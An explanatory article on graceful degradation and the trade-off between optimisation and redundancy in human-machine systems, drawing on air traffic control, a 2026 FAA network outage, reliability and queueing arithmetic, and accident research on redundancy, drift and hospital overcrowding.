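# Graceful degradation and the trade-off between optimisation and redundancy in human-machine systems

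## What graceful degradation, redundancy and optimisation mean

Graceful degradation is the step-by-step loss of function or performance when parts of a system fail or demand exceeds its capacity, while the essential functions keep working. Engineers usually apply the term to equipment, while specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, apply it to whole operations, including staff. Graceful degradation is in tension with optimisation, which means tuning a design to perform as well as possible on some measure under expected conditions. Spare equipment costs money, and staff kept ready for rare emergencies look idle on ordinary days, so a designer who optimises for ordinary days has a reason to remove both.

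Air traffic control shows the tension. A controller at a regional centre keeps aircraft apart over a large block of sky, using software that merges the radar feeds, projects each aircraft's path and warns when two paths come too close. If the software stops, the aircraft keep flying, and the controller has to separate them using the radio, perhaps a cruder radar picture, and memory of where each flight was going. The service has degraded gracefully, rather than collapsed, if the gaps between aircraft widen and fewer flights get through but the controller keeps track of the traffic and no two aircraft come dangerously close.

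Something close to this happened across the United States on 13 November 2026. Network trouble reached 17 of the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 22 regional centres, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. Some radio frequencies and radar feeds dropped out, but others kept working. The FAA halted nearly all departures until 8:15 that evening, and controllers used the equipment that still worked to land about 3,500 aircraft already in the air. The fault was in telecommunications, not decision-making software. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy ruled out an AI scheduling tool as the cause, as The Straits Times' *Thousands of US flights cancelled, delayed as air travel system recovers* reported.

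### Ways of failing

Fault tolerance is stricter than graceful degradation because a fault-tolerant system can lose a part without its users noticing. When the grid fails, a building whose backup generator supplies the same voltage is fault-tolerant, while one that dims its lights and slows its lifts degrades gracefully. A fail-safe system stops performing its function altogether but ends in a harmless state, as a train does if its brakes clamp on when the air pressure drops.

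A system is brittle if its performance collapses suddenly once conditions pass a limit, often after a long period when nothing seemed wrong. *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, Edwards and Lee's NASA review of the literature on air traffic control, gives the example of an autopilot that works until its rules no longer fit the situation and then disconnects. The pilots, who may not have known of any problem, then have to take over an aircraft they probably cannot control.

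An aircraft in flight cannot deal with a fault by stopping, so Edwards and Lee adopt a definition of graceful degradation that covers people as well as equipment, taken from a 2013 paper by Bertish and colleagues. A system degrades gracefully if it continues to meet its safety requirements despite the fault, "while and until demand is reduced to performance levels commensurate with the degraded capabilities". Other aspects of performance may decline, but safety must hold for as long as it takes to reduce demand, which may be seconds in a cockpit or hours across a continent's airspace.

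By this standard, the November outage had two outcomes. Service to flights in the air degraded gracefully, since controllers kept them apart while the halt on departures reduced traffic to what the damaged network could support. Departures stopped completely, which was safe for aircraft at the gate but miserable for their passengers. It therefore makes sense to assess how each function fails rather than apply one label to the whole system.

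Trajectory based operations, the plan that Edwards and Lee examine, is an example of optimisation. Computers would calculate each flight's path from gate to gate in latitude, longitude, altitude and time, and controllers would manage the traffic with narrower tolerances and smaller buffers. The same airspace could then hold more aircraft, though possibly more than a controller could handle by hand if the automation failed. Smaller buffers also leave less room for error. In one calculation that the review cites, an MD82 airliner ten per cent heavier than the computer assumed reaches the top of its climb 16 nautical miles late. Such an error may not matter when aircraft are widely spaced, but somebody has to correct it when they are close together.

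### Redundancy and spare capacity

Redundancy means having more than one way to perform a function, so that the function can continue if one of them fails. In the simplest form, active duplication, two or more channels do the same job at the same time, so if one fails the others are already running. If the channels produce answers, comparing the answers or taking a vote can also expose a faulty channel.

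A standby does nothing until the working unit fails. This saves wear and power, but a person or device then has to detect the failure and switch over. In one common arrangement, the main computer sends the standby a regular signal, and the standby takes over when the signal stops. An error in this switching logic can leave both computers active, or neither.

Redundancy by a different method means performing a function by something other than its usual means. Chokshi explains in *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* that pilots and controllers talk by voice radio, with backup and emergency frequencies, but can also fall back on text messages and satellite links. A control tower that has lost its radio can signal to a pilot with coloured lights, and the pilot can acknowledge by rocking the wings. A lamp conveys far less than a voice, so a different method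 often provides graceful degradation rather than full fault tolerance. The method can also be unofficial. In 2007 a truck hit a pole carrying telephone lines and cut off communications at the Memphis centre, with roughly 200 aircraft in its airspace. Edwards and Lee report that the centre had no local procedure for the emergency and that the controllers used their own mobile phones.

Spare capacity, or slack, is the capacity that normal demand leaves unused. It differs from redundancy, which means having more than one way to do the same work. A single radio channel that is busy half the time has plenty of spare capacity but no redundancy. Two routers that each run at 90 per cent of their limit look redundant on a wiring diagram, but if one fails, the other's load, the work it must handle in a given time, rises to 180 per cent of its capacity. The remaining router then reaches saturation,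 the point at which it can respond to no further demand. This kind of redundancy works only if each channel has enough spare capacity to carry the other's load as well as its own.

A backup line can also carry the traffic that disrupts a network. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports the account of the November outage that FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress. A technician was installing a router at a remote site in Arkansas, unaware of a defect in the primary fibre-optic line. The installation set off excessive traffic through the backup copper line. Older equipment on the network received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable.

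### The arithmetic of independent parts

Reliability engineers put numbers on redundancy by giving each part a probability *r* of working when needed. Suppose that two parts run in parallel, that either can do the whole job, and that they fail independently, so that the failure of one makes the failure of the other no more likely. Both fail with probability (1 − *r*)², and the pair works with probability

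1 − (1 − *r*)².

For *r* = 0.9 the result is 0.99. One extra part has cut the failures from one in ten to one in a hundred.

This assumes that a broken part falls silent, or at least that somebody can tell which part is broken. If parts can give wrong answers, two of them can only disagree. A third allows a vote. Two-out-of-three voting succeeds if all three parts are right, with probability *r*³, or if exactly two are, with probability 3*r*²(1 − *r*). The sum is

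3*r*² − 2*r*³.

For *r* = 0.9 this gives 0.972. Three parts with a vote are slightly less reliable than two in parallel, because rejecting a wrong answer that looks right is a harder task.

| Reliability of one part | Two in parallel | Two-out-of-three vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.972 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.352 |

The bottom row matters for any scheme that relies on several checkers. On these assumptions, parallel parts always help, but voting helps only if each part is right more than half the time. If three parts are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 35 per cent of the time, which is worse than one part alone.

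One origin of the field is *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures by the mathematician von Neumann (1952), published in 1956. Von Neumann treats error as a normal part of how a machine works and examines how far the arrangement of unreliable parts can suppress it. In the simplest scheme, three identical machines receive the same data and the system uses the majority's answer. If each machine errs with probability η, the majority errs with probability 3η² − 2η³, which is the voting formula applied to errors instead of successes.

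von Neumann also allowed for a faulty voter. If the voter errs with probability ε, the chance of a wrong output is

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

A voter that errs one time in a hundred would lower the 0.972 above to about 0.963. In a long chain of such stages, the error can settle at a stable level below one half if the voter's error rate, ε, is below one in six. At one in six or above, errors accumulate until the final output is no better than a coin toss.

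A second scheme replaced every line in the machine with a large bundle of parallel lines. Von Neumann calculated that a computer of 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 lines in each bundle to run eight hours between errors. In the lectures, he called such copying impractical with the components of the day, though perhaps not with those of the future.

All these results depend on the safeguards being independent. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause disables or misleads several supposedly separate safeguards at once. CBS News' *Outdated infrastructure is to blame for hours long ground stop* describes an example at Dallas, where cut cables affected both the primary and the secondary data paths.

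### People and machines as one system

An air traffic controller and the software they use form a joint system, meaning people and machines that perform a task together and are judged by their combined result. Even an excellent warning tool adds nothing to that result if controllers ignore it. Edwards and Lee complain that research on graceful degradation has mostly looked at the technology and neglected the people, although in air traffic control it is largely people who detect faults and recover from them.

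Routine performance is how well the joint system does while the automation works as intended, and failure performance is how well it does when the automation stops or errs. A blank screen is obvious, but operators may not notice a wrong position on a working screen. According to The Straits Times, Duffy said the system was shut down in the November outage because the routers had begun to deliver inconsistent data. A fallback is the person, procedure or machine that takes over a function when the usual one fails.

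How much there is to take over depends on how much the machine was doing. The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors standard, defines automation as a device's independent performance of a function that a human formerly carried out. The usual way to grade it comes from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, who wanted an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. Their model divides a task into four stages:

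1. Gathering information. The software combines several radar feeds into one display.
2. Analysing it. The software projects the flight paths and finds two that will come too close.
3. Choosing an action. The software recommends that one aircraft turn left.
4. Carrying out the action. The software sends the instruction to the aircraft.

The degree of automation is how much of this the machine does. It rises when the machine takes on later stages or does more within a stage. For example, software that offers a controller one possible turn to accept or reject is more automated than software that lists three to choose from. The scheme is older than current AI but also applies to it. *Impacts of machine learning on work* uses the same four stages and treats the middle two, analysis and choice, as essentially matching an action to a set of input conditions.

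### Two curves

The trade-off can be shown on a graph of the joint system's performance against the severity of failure, from no fault to the loss of all automation. The curve for a brittle, highly tuned design starts high and drops steeply, while the curve for a gracefully degrading design starts lower, slopes gently and crosses the first at some point.

In an invented example, the tuned design handles 60 flights an hour when everything works and 10 when the main tools fail, while the gentler design handles 50 and 35. If the tools are down one per cent of the time, the tuned design averages 59.5 flights an hour and the gentler design 49.85. The tools would have to be down more than 28 per cent of the time for the gentler design to have the higher average. But if 30 flights must land during an hour when the tools are down, the gentler design can land them all, while the tuned design leaves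 20 in the air. This shortfall is not visible in the average, and the definition that Bertish and colleagues gave does not permit it, because that definition requires a minimum level of safety.

The definitions do not require the curves to cross. One design might perform better than another at every point, and then there would be no trade-off. People who build and study these systems disagree on two empirical questions: how common such designs are, and how much routine performance must be given up for a gentle slope where they are not available. Some would tune the whole system for peak performance, because they judge a design by its results over all its operating hours and expect the routine gains to outweigh the rare losses. Others would keep spare capacity and duplicate checks, accepting lower routine performance so that margins are already in place when something fails. A third group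 would build the ability to adapt. They doubt that anyone can list the failures in advance, so they focus on helping people and organisations change how they work when conditions change.

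## The case for tuning the whole system to peak performance

The case for tuning rests on the ordinary hours that make up most of a system's working life. In the two invented air traffic designs, the gentler one handles ten fewer flights an hour than the tuned one while the tools work. If the airspace is busy for 16 hours a day and the tools work 99 per cent of the time, about 158 flights a day have to wait or never leave. Their passengers are worse off because of the spare capacity, although no accident report will mention them. So is a patient who stays on a waiting list while a hospital keeps a ward empty for an epidemic, or an applicant whose file sits in a backlog because two officials read every file ahead of it.

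People who favour tuning can count the losses from failures along with the routine gains and choose the design with the best total. Because they tune the human and machine as one system, they would train an AI adviser on its team's results rather than on its own accuracy.

### Giving each task to whoever does it better

Tuning a joint system means deciding which tasks the machine should do. The classic treatment is *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), by ten psychologists advising the American board in charge of developing air navigation. Their comparison of human and machine abilities is now called the Fitts list.

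They credited people with keen senses (the eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night) and the ability to recognise familiar things under unfamiliar conditions, improvise, exercise judgement and reason from examples to general principles. They considered machines better at fast and powerful movement, routine work, computation, short-term storage and doing several things at once. In one flight test they cited, pilots who were disoriented when their blindfolds came off took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft by instruments, while an autopilot would react much faster.

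Many engineers took the list to mean that each task should go to whichever side does it better. Fitts and colleagues were more careful. They warned that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do, and they valued human flexibility as insurance against complete breakdown in an emergency. They also thought people were poor monitors because they get bored and sometimes fall asleep, and concluded that "in general machines should monitor humans". For example, equipment might prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space.

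Software now does much of what the psychologists of 1951 reserved for people, including recognising objects and drawing general rules from examples. Each time machines improve, engineers have to compare them with people again, and most of the tasks they reassign go to the machine. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, writes that the prevailing habit is to automate as much as possible, and that many control engineers regard the human as "a mere disturbance in the system".

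Cummings would divide work between people and computers by the type of task and the amount of uncertainty. Holding an aircraft on its heading, altitude and speed means correcting small errors with reliable sensors. Computers do this better than people, who struggle to concentrate for more than 20 or 30 minutes. Route planning also follows rules, but a computer's best route may be useless if its data omits a storm or an accident, so a person using planning software can do better than either alone. Consistency can also cause problems, as with driverless mining trucks, which follow their paths so exactly that they wear ruts in the road unless programmers add some variation.

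Trajectory based operations apply this division of labour to a whole airspace. In the plan Edwards and Lee describe, the computed paths would account for weather, restricted airspace and the airline's preferred route. Controllers would give fewer turn-by-turn instructions and spend more time supervising the tools and keeping flights on schedule. Traffic in Europe and the United States had already outgrown the technology's capacity, so narrower tolerances would be clearly valuable because they would make room for more aircraft. An optimiser would object that limiting traffic to what a controller could handle unaided sacrifices capacity all the time to prepare for an occasional outage. Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how often outages happen and how bad they are.

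### The break-even rule

Suppose that a further step of automation improves the joint system's result by *G* in each hour of routine operation and worsens it by *L* in each hour of failure, compared with the less automated design under the same conditions. If failures take up a share *f* of the time, the average change per hour is

(1 − *f*)*G* − *fL*.

The step pays if this is above zero, which means that

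*f* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

With *G* = 2 and *L* = 40, the threshold is 2/42, or about 4.8 per cent. One hour of failure cancels twenty hours of routine gain. If the automation is down one per cent of the time, 1,000 hours bring 1,980 units of gain and 400 of loss, so the step is well worth taking. At five per cent, the gain is 1,900 and the loss 2,000, so the designer should leave the task with people.

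Some backups are still worthwhile under this rule. If a standby tool would cut *L* from 40 to 20, and failures take up one per cent of the time, it saves an average of 0.2 units an hour. An optimiser would install it only if it cost less than that.

The share *f* has to include the hours when the automation is wrong and nobody notices, as well as those when it is visibly down. Under the rule, one loss of 40 counts the same as forty losses of 1. Anyone who finds that too tolerant of disasters can give large losses extra weight in the same calculation.

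### How safeguards can make a system less safe

Some safeguards do not make a system safer, although the break-even rule treats safeguards as a way to gain safety by giving up output. In *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argues that adding warnings and safeguards makes a system more complex, which may create new kinds of accident. He sees the greatest danger where parts interact in ways that operators cannot follow and where trouble in one part spreads quickly to others, a property he calls tight coupling.

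*Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes how an added safety feature caused part of the core to melt at the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966. Engineers had installed a piece of zirconium inside the reactor as an extra safeguard, but it broke off and blocked the flow of coolant.

Less dramatic examples are common. Edwards and Lee mention a new decision tool for controllers whose advice at first conflicted with that of the older tools beside it. McGrath's *Redundancy vs Resilience* (2018) reports that duplicate railway signalling equipment has sometimes raised costs while reducing both performance and safety margins.

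The political scientist Scott Sagan developed the argument after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when American officials were hurrying to post more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warned that the extra guards could increase the risk they were meant to reduce. One reason is that every added component brings some chance of a common-cause failure. For example, an extra guard might be working for the terrorists, or an extra aircraft engine might explode.

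Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives a worked example with deliberately terrible engines. Each has a one-in-ten chance of failing during a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. The aircraft can fly on any one engine. If *p* is the chance that an engine fails, *q* the share of failures that are explosions and *n* the number of engines, the chance of losing the aircraft is

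1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ + (*p*(1 − *q*))ⁿ.

The first part, 1 − (1 − *pq*)ⁿ, is the chance of at least one explosion, and the rest is the chance that every engine stops without exploding.

| Engines | At least one explodes | All stop without an explosion | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 10.0% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.8% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 0.07% | 3.0% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.007% | 3.9% |

A second engine makes the aircraft much safer, but a third and fourth make it less safe, because by then an explosion is much more likely to cause a loss than the failure of every engine. Boeing used a similar analysis, with far more reliable engines, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines than with more. A real explosion occurred in July 1989, when the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 blew up and the fragments cut all three of the aircraft's hydraulic systems.

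Unlike engines, people know about their backups, and they may take less care because they expect others to catch what they miss. Sagan calls this social shirking. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, equates it with bystander apathy, the experimentally confirmed effect that the more people witness a crime, the less likely anyone is to report it.

It is harder to show that shirking caused a particular accident. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects the mistake went unnoticed partly because there were so many reviewers, but offers no evidence about how carefully any of them looked. Experimenters can test the effect more directly by having two people check the same items.

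Whether extra guards help depends heavily on how much each one makes the others shirk. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's illustrative model, in which a lone guard is 75 per cent effective and each added guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. If any one guard can stop an attack, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84 per cent, and useless with six. Bunn changed one assumption, so that each new guard reduced the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value. The force then reaches about 92 per cent with five guards and slowly declines as more are added. If the reduction is only five per cent, adding guards soon brings the force close to 100 per cent. Bunn knew of no public data that would show which curve is right, and read Sagan's article as a warning to think before hiring guards rather than advice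 against hiring them.

Organisations may also use added safety to run faster or take more risk, which Sagan calls overcompensation. The main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke up after launch in January 1986. A joint in its booster rocket had two rubber seals, called O-rings, with the second as a backup. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints Sagan's account of the debate the night before the launch. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the company responsible for the booster, at first supported a delay because of the cold. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second ring. The cold had made both rings less resilient, and both failed.

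The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues instead that NASA made the decision because it had gradually come to accept risky operations as normal, and because the engineers who objected lacked the data its rules required. Sagan replies that this does not explain why nobody insisted on more time. The managers' own statements show that they relied on the second ring, but not that they would have waited if there had been only one.

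The three mechanisms are probably not equally dangerous. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulates a growing guard force based on Sagan's hypotheses. In the simulation, infiltrators among the guards could make security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted guards and made the damage from infiltrators worse. Overcompensation did not make security fall by itself, but it left the system more exposed to a common-cause failure. The model used no real security data, so its results show what follows from the hypotheses, not how often these problems occur.

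Optimisers can use these arguments against duplicate equipment and duplicate checks, but Perrow's work only partly supports them, because tight coupling was half of his diagnosis and tuning often tightens it. Dulac and colleagues agree that redundancy is among the costliest and least effective ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove hazards, simplify designs and loosen the links between parts. They also think air traffic control is safe largely because controllers keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake in time. An optimiser may therefore have good grounds for removing a third checker but much weaker grounds for reducing the distance between aircraft.

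### When nobody knows the failure rate

Critics of the break-even rule object that nobody has the two numbers it requires. Designers of a new system do not know how often it will fail, and the worst failure may be so bad that no figure for *L* seems large enough.

The optimiser's reply is that both numbers belong in the calculation as estimates. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, defines risk as uncertainty about undesirable events and their consequences, so uncertainty is what the method is for. Suppose that *L* is probably 40 but has a one-in-ten chance of being 1,000. Its expected value is 136, and with *G* = 2 the threshold falls from 4.8 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. The designer has allowed for a possible disaster without knowing whether it will happen. (This shortcut assumes that failures are no more frequent in the cases where they are worse.)

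Refusing to estimate *L* does not avoid the problem either, because someone who turns down a gain of 2 when failures take up one per cent of the time is acting as if *L* were at least 198, and might as well state and defend that figure. Making *L* infinite does not help, because it would rule out any step that made a disaster even slightly more likely, however large the benefit. Replying to Sagan in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, Apostolakis (2004) similarly argued that redundancy had little relevance to nuclear security and that estimates of risk should guide the decision.

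Estimates can still be badly wrong. In June 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways Boeing 747 over the Indian Ocean. According to Downer, the industry had thought a failure of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of one as an instrument fault. The engines restarted after the aircraft descended out of the ash. The industry's confidence came from having four engines and assuming that they would fail independently, so the episode is embarrassing for defenders of redundancy as well as for anyone else who trusts small probabilities.

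Downer adds that airliners are generally as safe as regulators predict, but mainly because regulators insist that new designs closely resemble old ones with long service records. Estimates of *f* and *L* deserve similar trust when they come from years of operating a similar system. Trajectory based operations would change both the controller's job and the spacing of traffic, so records from today's airspace are a much weaker guide to how often the new system would fail and how much loss each failure would cause.

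## The case for keeping spare capacity and duplicate checks

People who want to keep spare capacity and duplicate checks think decisions are biased towards cutting them because the savings are easier to show than the benefits. A manager who closes a spare ward can point to the saving in next year's budget, but nobody can identify the patients it would have taken in a future epidemic. The benefit of a reserve appears only in an emergency, sometimes after somebody has removed it. Supporters of redundancy also trust estimates of failure rates less than optimisers do, because a system tuned closely to expected conditions may be fragile to unforeseen events.

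### Landau's defence of duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau made the classic case for redundancy in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. It opens with a flight that had a rudder problem soon after take-off. The aircraft landed safely, and the pilot later explained that he had used its other features to make up for the rudder. Landau concluded that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is very redundant.

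Administrators of the time treated duplication as waste. Their ideal organisation gave each unit its own job, with no overlap, which works only if every unit is perfectly reliable. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), a blog post that applies Landau to American weapons buying, calculates that if a process has 100 steps and each works 99 per cent of the time, the whole process works only 36.6 per cent of the time. If every step has an independent duplicate that can do the whole job, each step works 99.99 per cent of the time and the whole process about 99 per cent. Doubling the equipment therefore cuts failures from about 63 in a hundred to about one. Landau learned from von Neumann that complete safety may cost too much, but that a great deal of safety can be affordable because each added duplicate multiplies reliability.

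Duplication also exposes mistakes. Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) reprints Landau's warning that an organisation with only the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect error. Suppose an official decides 100 yes-or-no applications and gets 90 right, but nothing in the files shows which ten are wrong. If a second, equally accurate official reads the same files independently, the two disagree on 18 of them. Those 18 include nine of the first official's ten mistakes, and both officials get the tenth wrong. Catching the nine takes a second reading of every file and a third look at the 18.

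Landau wanted governments to treat policies the same way and run competing ones side by side, so that each could be compared with an alternative. Acquisition Talk cites space launches, which cost the US Defense Department more than $400 million each on average until SpaceX showed that one could cost less than $100 million. The post attributes the loss of such rivals to the budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced as defence secretary. A reader replied that McNamara's analysts had also favoured the highly redundant nuclear triad of bombers, land-based missiles and submarines, which suggests that people who count costs carefully can still decide to pay for duplicates.

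*Redundancy in Public Transit* tests the idea on American cities. In the San Francisco Bay Area, separate agencies ran buses and rapid rail through some of the same areas. The bus agency had two long strikes and the rail agency had mechanical trouble and labour disputes, but because the two were nearly independent, a failure at one did not impair the other. Together they were more reliable than either alone. Washington achieved good reliability with a single agency, which did better than expected largely because its engineers had chosen a conservative technical design. It also saved several million dollars a year by cutting bus routes that ran parallel to the railway.

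In October 1989, the Loma Prieta earthquake broke the Bay Bridge and several elevated freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to ACCESS Magazine's *Redundancy*, commuters switched to other bridges, ferries and the underused rail tunnel beneath the bay, and nearly all of them got to work without great delay. Santa Cruz, which had only one major road across the mountains to the rest of the region, was almost cut off. Santa Cruz was also nearer the epicentre, so the comparison is imperfect. The article also credits employers who changed working hours and travellers who found their own way round the damage, which they could do only because other routes existed.

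### Why queues grow suddenly

Spare capacity also matters when nothing has broken, because work does not arrive evenly. Suppose an official checks applications flagged by software and can do ten an hour, at an average of six minutes each. If an average of nine arrive each hour, the official is busy 90 per cent of the time, and a manager might see the remaining six minutes of each hour as waste.

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time that an application spends waiting and under review is

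*T* = *S*/(1 − *ρ*),

where *S* is the average time that one check takes and *ρ* is utilisation, the share of the time that the official is busy. The formula follows from two steps. A new application finds *N* others ahead of it on average, including the one on the desk, and leaves after the official has dealt with all of them and then with it, so *T* = (*N* + 1)*S*. If applications arrive at a rate *λ* and each stays for a time *T*, the average number present is *N* = *λT*. Since *ρ* = *λS*, putting the second equation into the first gives *T* = *ρT* + *S*, which rearranges to the formula.

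| Utilisation | Average time in the system | With six-minute checks | Time to clear the backlog from a one-hour stoppage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 service times | 12 minutes | 1 hour |
| 80% | 5 service times | 30 minutes | 4 hours |
| 90% | 10 service times | 1 hour | 9 hours |
| 95% | 20 service times | 2 hours | 19 hours |

An official who can process ten applications an hour and receives five takes an average of 12 minutes per application, including waiting. One more application an hour raises that to 15 minutes. If the official already receives nine an hour, an extra half an application an hour doubles the average from one hour to two. At ten an hour the queue grows without limit. The average number of applications on hand is *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*), where *ρ* is the share of capacity in use. Spare capacity also affects how quickly the official recovers from a fault. An official working at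 90 per cent of capacity who loses an hour to a computer fault has nine more applications waiting and can reduce the backlog by only one an hour.

The formula depends on strong assumptions. There is one server, nobody leaves the queue before being served, and the average arrival rate stays steady and below capacity for long enough for the queue to settle. Applications arrive at random and independently of one another. Processing times vary widely and follow an exponential distribution, so the time already spent on a case does not help predict how much remains.

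These figures depend on the assumptions. If every check takes exactly six minutes, the average time at 90 per cent utilisation falls from 10 service times to 5.5. If applications also arrive at perfectly even intervals, nobody waits until the official is fully busy. If two officials share one queue and each is busy 90 per cent of the time, the average falls to about 5.3 service times. Managers can therefore shorten queues by smoothing the work or pooling staff rather than paying people to be idle. But while some randomness remains, the average time still rises sharply as utilisation nears 100 per cent.

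Computers also need spare capacity. A server whose processor is kept as close to fully busy as possible has no room for a burst of traffic, or even for a new feature that takes slightly more computing on each request. In Made of Bugs' *Efficiency trades off against resiliency*, a programmer describes having long believed, mistakenly, that a well-run server should operate this way.

### The drift towards the boundary

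Even managers who know about queues may end up with too little slack. Rasmussen (1997) offered an explanation in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, after decades of research on industrial accidents at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory. His model represents an organisation's way of working as a point moving within three boundaries. The organisation goes bankrupt if the point crosses the first, staff have more work than they will accept if it crosses the second, and they lose control and may have an accident if it crosses the third.

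Managers push for lower costs, which moves the system's operating point away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier ways to do the job, which moves it away from overload. Both pressures push it towards the accident boundary, so the safety margin can disappear without anyone being reckless. Small everyday changes in how people work add random variation, which Rasmussen likens to the motion of molecules in a gas, and give everyone plenty of chances to discover a cheaper or easier way.

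Duplicate safeguards can make the drift harder to see. If a plant has several layers of protection and somebody bypasses one, nothing happens, because the others still work. Each person's shortcut is safe only if other people, who may work in different departments, have not taken theirs. Downer gives the example of the Boeing 737, whose rudder control had a main slide and a second one in reserve. In 1995 the FAA pointed out that the reserve slide was so rarely used that it could fail unnoticed and leave the aircraft one failure away from disaster for long periods.

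Rasmussen saw this pattern in the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge in 1987. People responsible for passenger numbers, cargo, schedules and docking had each tried to save time or money, and none of them could see how their decisions combined. He argued that without the final slip, some other ordinary variation would probably have caused an accident later. This is hard to test because investigators seldom study organisations that economised for years without an accident. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation in which the pressures he identified are enough to cause the drift, but the simulation does not show how common or how fast drift is in real organisations.

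### Hospitals that "go solid"

Cook and Rasmussen's *Going solid* (2005) applied the model to hospitals. The title is slang from nuclear power stations. A steam boiler is manageable while it holds both water and steam, but if it fills completely with water, it abruptly becomes dangerous and hard to control. A hospital similarly goes solid when every unit is full.

Hospital units used to be loosely coupled, the reverse of the tight coupling that worried Perrow. If intensive care was full, a new patient could wait in the recovery room. Better management and information systems then let hospitals fill beds that would once have stood empty, which removed this spare capacity. In one large American hospital, a surgical team was finishing a routine operation when recovery room staff said they had no space because one of their patients needed an intensive care bed. The patient in that bed was well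 enough for an ordinary ward, but the ward bed was taken by someone waiting for a relative to drive them home. Without spare beds, a delay in that one discharge could hold up the operating theatre.

The hospital stayed in this state for about five weeks. Senior managers became involved in decisions about individual beds, and nurses matched each new surgical patient to an expected discharge. In another case that Cook and Rasmussen describe, staff anaesthetised a patient, assuming that an intensive care bed would come free. The patient due to leave that bed got worse, so staff cancelled the operation.

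Staff in a full hospital also have reasons to hide spare beds. They may say that an empty bed is still being cleaned, or keep a recovered patient in intensive care to hold the bed for their own next surgical patient. These tactics help one unit but keep the hospital full. Cook and Rasmussen present cases and a model but do not count the patients harmed. They acknowledge that a full hospital can do well financially because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients.

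### If spare capacity soon fills up

An optimiser can object that spare capacity is pointless because new work will soon fill it. Cook and Rasmussen themselves cite a "law of stretched systems", which holds that people respond to every improvement by working the system harder until it is again at capacity. Rasmussen also expected people to adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up. If the redesign that widened the margin also made the loss of control more abrupt, they may end up less safe than before.

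The best reply from defenders of spare capacity is to decide in advance what may use it. Made of Bugs notes that standby servers can run low-priority work, as long as operators can drop it immediately when another server fails. A hospital could use its reserve beds for operations that can safely wait, but it would have to stop scheduling them before the last bed was taken, because it would be too late to postpone an operation once the patient was under anaesthetic.

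Somebody also has to keep defending spare capacity against the pressure to economise. Rasmussen thought safety campaigns could do this, but only for as long as they continued. He put more hope in showing people where the boundary of safe operation lies and letting them practise near it. He argued that working close to a known boundary may be safer than demanding a large margin that erodes unpredictably. His argument weakens the case for simply enlarging margins, but it supports measuring the margin that remains and making it as visible as the budget.

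Slack can also disappear when demand has not grown. Kidder, in *Capacity Is Created, Not Built*, cites a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open* which found that average occupancy in American hospitals rose from 63.9 per cent in 2009–2019 to 75.3 per cent in the year to April 2024. Staffed beds fell from about 802,000 to 674,000. Multiplying beds by occupancy gives roughly 512,000 occupied beds in the earlier period and 508,000 in the later one. The number of patients hardly changed, but the reserve of empty staffed beds shrank from about 290,000 to 166,000 because hospitals staffed fewer beds.

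### How much is enough

The harder objection is that "keep some slack" leaves open how much to keep. Gooroo's *Planning beds bed occupancy and risk* (2019) reports that one national body linked long emergency waits in English hospitals to bed occupancy above 92 per cent, while another put the level at 88 per cent. It adds that no single figure is right everywhere and that smaller, higher-risk groups of beds need lower occupancy.

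Smaller units need proportionally more slack because their patient numbers vary more relative to the average. If patients fall ill independently, the number needing a bed varies from day to day by about the square root of its average. A unit that averages 16 patients varies by about 4, and one that averages 400 varies by about 20. To have enough beds on roughly 98 days in a hundred, each needs its average plus twice that variation. The small unit therefore needs 24 beds and runs at 67 per cent occupancy, while the large one needs 440 and runs at 91 per cent. Planners can calculate the slack that ordinary variation requires, and even someone trying to optimise the system should accept it.

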